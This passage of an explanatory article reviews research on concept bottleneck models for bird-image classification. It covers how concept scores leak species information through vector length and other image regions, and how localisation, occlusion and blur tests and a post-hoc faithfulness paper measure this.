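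The fall measures more than cheating. A small square can cut off a long beak or a wing pattern, so the network also loses legitimate evidence, and concept accuracy falls too. Restricting the area also meant using a different network, which may have introduced other differences. The researchers therefore treat the result as evidence about where the information enters, not as an exact breakdown.

Adding the species loss to the training of the 33-pixel network raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The scores became more useful for identifying species as they became less accurate measures of their own concepts. Species accuracy alone would have shown only the improvement.

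Species information can also enter through the length of the activation vector. A standard concept score is

w·h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the concept's weights and the activation vector. For w = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the score is 3. Doubling h to (6, 8) doubles the score to 6, although the angle is the same. A longer vector can therefore raise many concept scores at once without pointing more towards any of the concepts.

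In a standard bottleneck, Saralajew and colleagues attributed 99.7% of the variation in scores to the lengths of the two vectors and 0.3% to the angle between them. When both lengths were fixed, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. The species prediction had relied on information in the lengths that no concept's name describes.

### Where in the picture the evidence lies

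The bird dataset marks the position of 15 body parts, so researchers can check whether a "red wing" score comes from the wing. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) turned this check into a benchmark in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They used gradients to estimate which point in the picture affected a concept score most, drew a box 90 pixels wide around it, and checked whether the box contained the body part that the concept describes.

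The box contained the right part only 12% to 26% of the time for standard bottlenecks built on eight different networks, and 11% to 46% of the time for post-hoc bottlenecks. Huang and colleagues' design, which compares separate regions of the image with learned examples of body parts, reached 42% to 70%. Its species accuracy was similar, and its training didn't use part positions.

This test is limited because a gradient map only estimates which area mattered. A deep layer can also mix information from across the photograph, so a position in that layer may not correspond to the same position in the photograph. A poor result could partly reflect an inaccurate map.

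The 33-pixel network of Saralajew and colleagues avoids this problem because each score comes from one known square. They counted how often the centre of that square was within about 34 pixels of the right body part, and compared networks trained on species labels with networks trained on labels for each photograph.

| Concepts about | Trained on species labels | Trained on photograph labels |
|---|---|---|
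| Head and beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wings | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Legs | 3% | 4% |

When all photographs of a species had the same concept labels, the network mostly used the bird's head to predict concepts about its body, wings and tail. The head is a good guide to the species, and the species determines the labels, so the network predicts "yellow wings" well even when the wings are hidden. Labeling each photograph separately makes this shortcut less reliable, because the labels can change when the wings are out of view.

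A stricter check used pairs of concepts with the same property on different body parts, such as a white throat and a white belly. The square for one concept should be closer to its own body part than to the other. It was closer 51.9% of the time with species labels and 56.9% with photograph labels, compared with 50% by chance.

So small squares limit how much of the bird can affect a score, but the labels determine which part does. This can make corrections misleading, although Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections directly.

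Finding the square on the wing would rule out the head as a substitute for that photograph, but the network could still be responding to the wing's pattern instead of its colour. The comparison also included only concepts that were present and that the network had detected, so it doesn't show why a network reports concepts that are absent.

### Hiding the evidence

Another test hides the relevant body part and measures how much the concept score drops. It works on any image network, including those with no usable map. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a standard bottleneck gave a bird an 86.4% probability of having a grey forehead, and still gave 82.7% after they removed the bird's entire head from the picture.

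If the concept score drops when the relevant part of a picture is hidden, that alone doesn't show that the score depends on that part, because any damage to the picture may lower it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared hiding the relevant part with hiding an unrelated one. The table shows the average change in the concept score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

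| Pictures and model | Relevant part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds, concept embeddings | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes, standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Simple shapes, standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |

On the bird photographs, the choice of which part to hide made almost no difference. The network apparently predicted the colour of a hidden tail from the rest of the bird, which was possible because bird concepts are strongly correlated. If every species with a red crown also has red wings, a score based only on the crown will match the "red wings" labels perfectly.

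The simple shapes had no such correlations, because each picture contained triangles and squares whose types were independent of one another, and the standard bottleneck passed the test. The same network failed a harsher test, in which Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging change to the pixels outside a shape's own area. They could always push the shape's concept score from one extreme to the other. Hiding part of a picture tests whether the network ordinarily relies on that part, while the search detects any sensitivity to other areas, including sensitivity to patterns that no real picture would contain.

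Saralajew and colleagues blurred body parts and used random blurs and blurs of unrelated parts as controls. They compared their 33-pixel network with the concept embedding model, both trained on species labels.

| Measure | 33-pixel network (scores from −1 to 1) | Concept embeddings (scores from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in score, right part blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Drop beyond that of a random blur | 0.355 | 0.017 |
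| Drop beyond that of an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Predicted species changed | 29.1% | 19.4% |

Blurring a body part barely changed the concept embedding model's scores, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The blur evidently affected something that f used and that the scores didn't show. This doesn't show that the network relied on that particular body part, because any blur might change some predictions.

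The two models differ in their underlying networks, score scales and preparation of the photographs, and the researchers tested them on different sets of examples. Saralajew and colleagues therefore advise comparing figures only within each model.

The 33-pixel network also relies on the head, although its average looks good. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, whereas blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

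In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on label-free bottlenecks by blacking out the area that showed a concept. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the scores kept 87% to 90% of their value. These percentages may overstate the problem, because σ flattens high scores. If the value before σ falls from 5 to 2, the score falls only from 0.993 to 0.881 and keeps 89% of its value. A user would see little change in the score even though the network had responded to the missing part.

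Jeon and colleagues also found that choosing the right concepts doesn't guarantee locating them accurately. One earlier design, trained with the help of an object detector, more often based its predictions on concepts that GPT-4o judged to be present, but it was worse at locating them than a bottleneck that chose its concepts less accurately.

If a score stays high after its evidence is removed from the picture, it doesn't measure what is visible. The fault may lie in the labels rather than the network. Training on species labels rewards a high curved-beak score even when the beak is hidden, which doesn't match how people read the score. If the score falls much more than it does under the control blurs, it depends on that part of the picture, but f may still give the score no weight.

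### A different meaning of faithfulness

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, from June 2026, uses "faithful" in another sense. It calls the step from activation vectors to concept scores faithful if the scores match the true concepts as closely as possible on the task's images. This definition is close to the Guide Labs team's interpretation condition, and it doesn't require the original network to use the concepts or the new classifier to give them any weight.

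The paper's main test replaces the trained classifier with the correct rule from concepts to classes. The accuracy of the concept scores doesn't always predict how accurate the rule's classifications will be. Scores learned from pictures of several objects that all shared the concept were only 70% accurate on single objects, yet the rule reached 99% accuracy with them. The learned directions almost matched the true ones (a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match), so probably only the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was wrong. Scores based on the object detector Grounding DINO were 85% accurate, but the rule reached only 4% with them. The detector often missed concepts that were present, and a model that mostly predicts "absent" can still get many labels right.

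Both checks need true concept labels, which people who build post-hoc bottlenecks usually lack. The paper therefore proposes a warning sign that doesn't require labels for the task. One trains a classifier to tell the pictures used to learn the concepts from the pictures of the task, and calculates

2(1 − 2e),

where e is its error rate. If the classifier can only guess, e is 0.5 and the result is 0. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the result is 1.6. Across pairs of four sets of computer-generated pictures, this number had a correlation above 0.9 with how much worse the concept scores became on the new pictures.

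A high value is a reason to distrust the scores, but a low value doesn't prove that they are correct. The method assumes that a concept means the same thing in both sets, and it can't detect wrong labels.

When another AI model supplies the labels, the paper measures how strongly the labelling errors correlate with the network's activations, because random errors mostly cancel out in training. Grounding DINO did slightly better on this measure than the two alternatives, with an average correlation of 0.142 compared with 0.152 and 0.155. But its scores did far worse than theirs under the correct rule, so the measure is a poor way to choose between labelling models with such similar correlations.

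Scores can also be faithful in the paper's sense and still leak. When the researchers learned the concepts from true labels on the task's own pictures, the scores contained no errors. Yet a standard measure of leakage, where zero means none, was 0.56 for the trained classifier. This was higher than for any of the three bottlenecks whose concepts came from other pictures. The scores correctly indicated which concepts were present, but the classifier also used differences between scores that were unrelated to the concepts they were named for.
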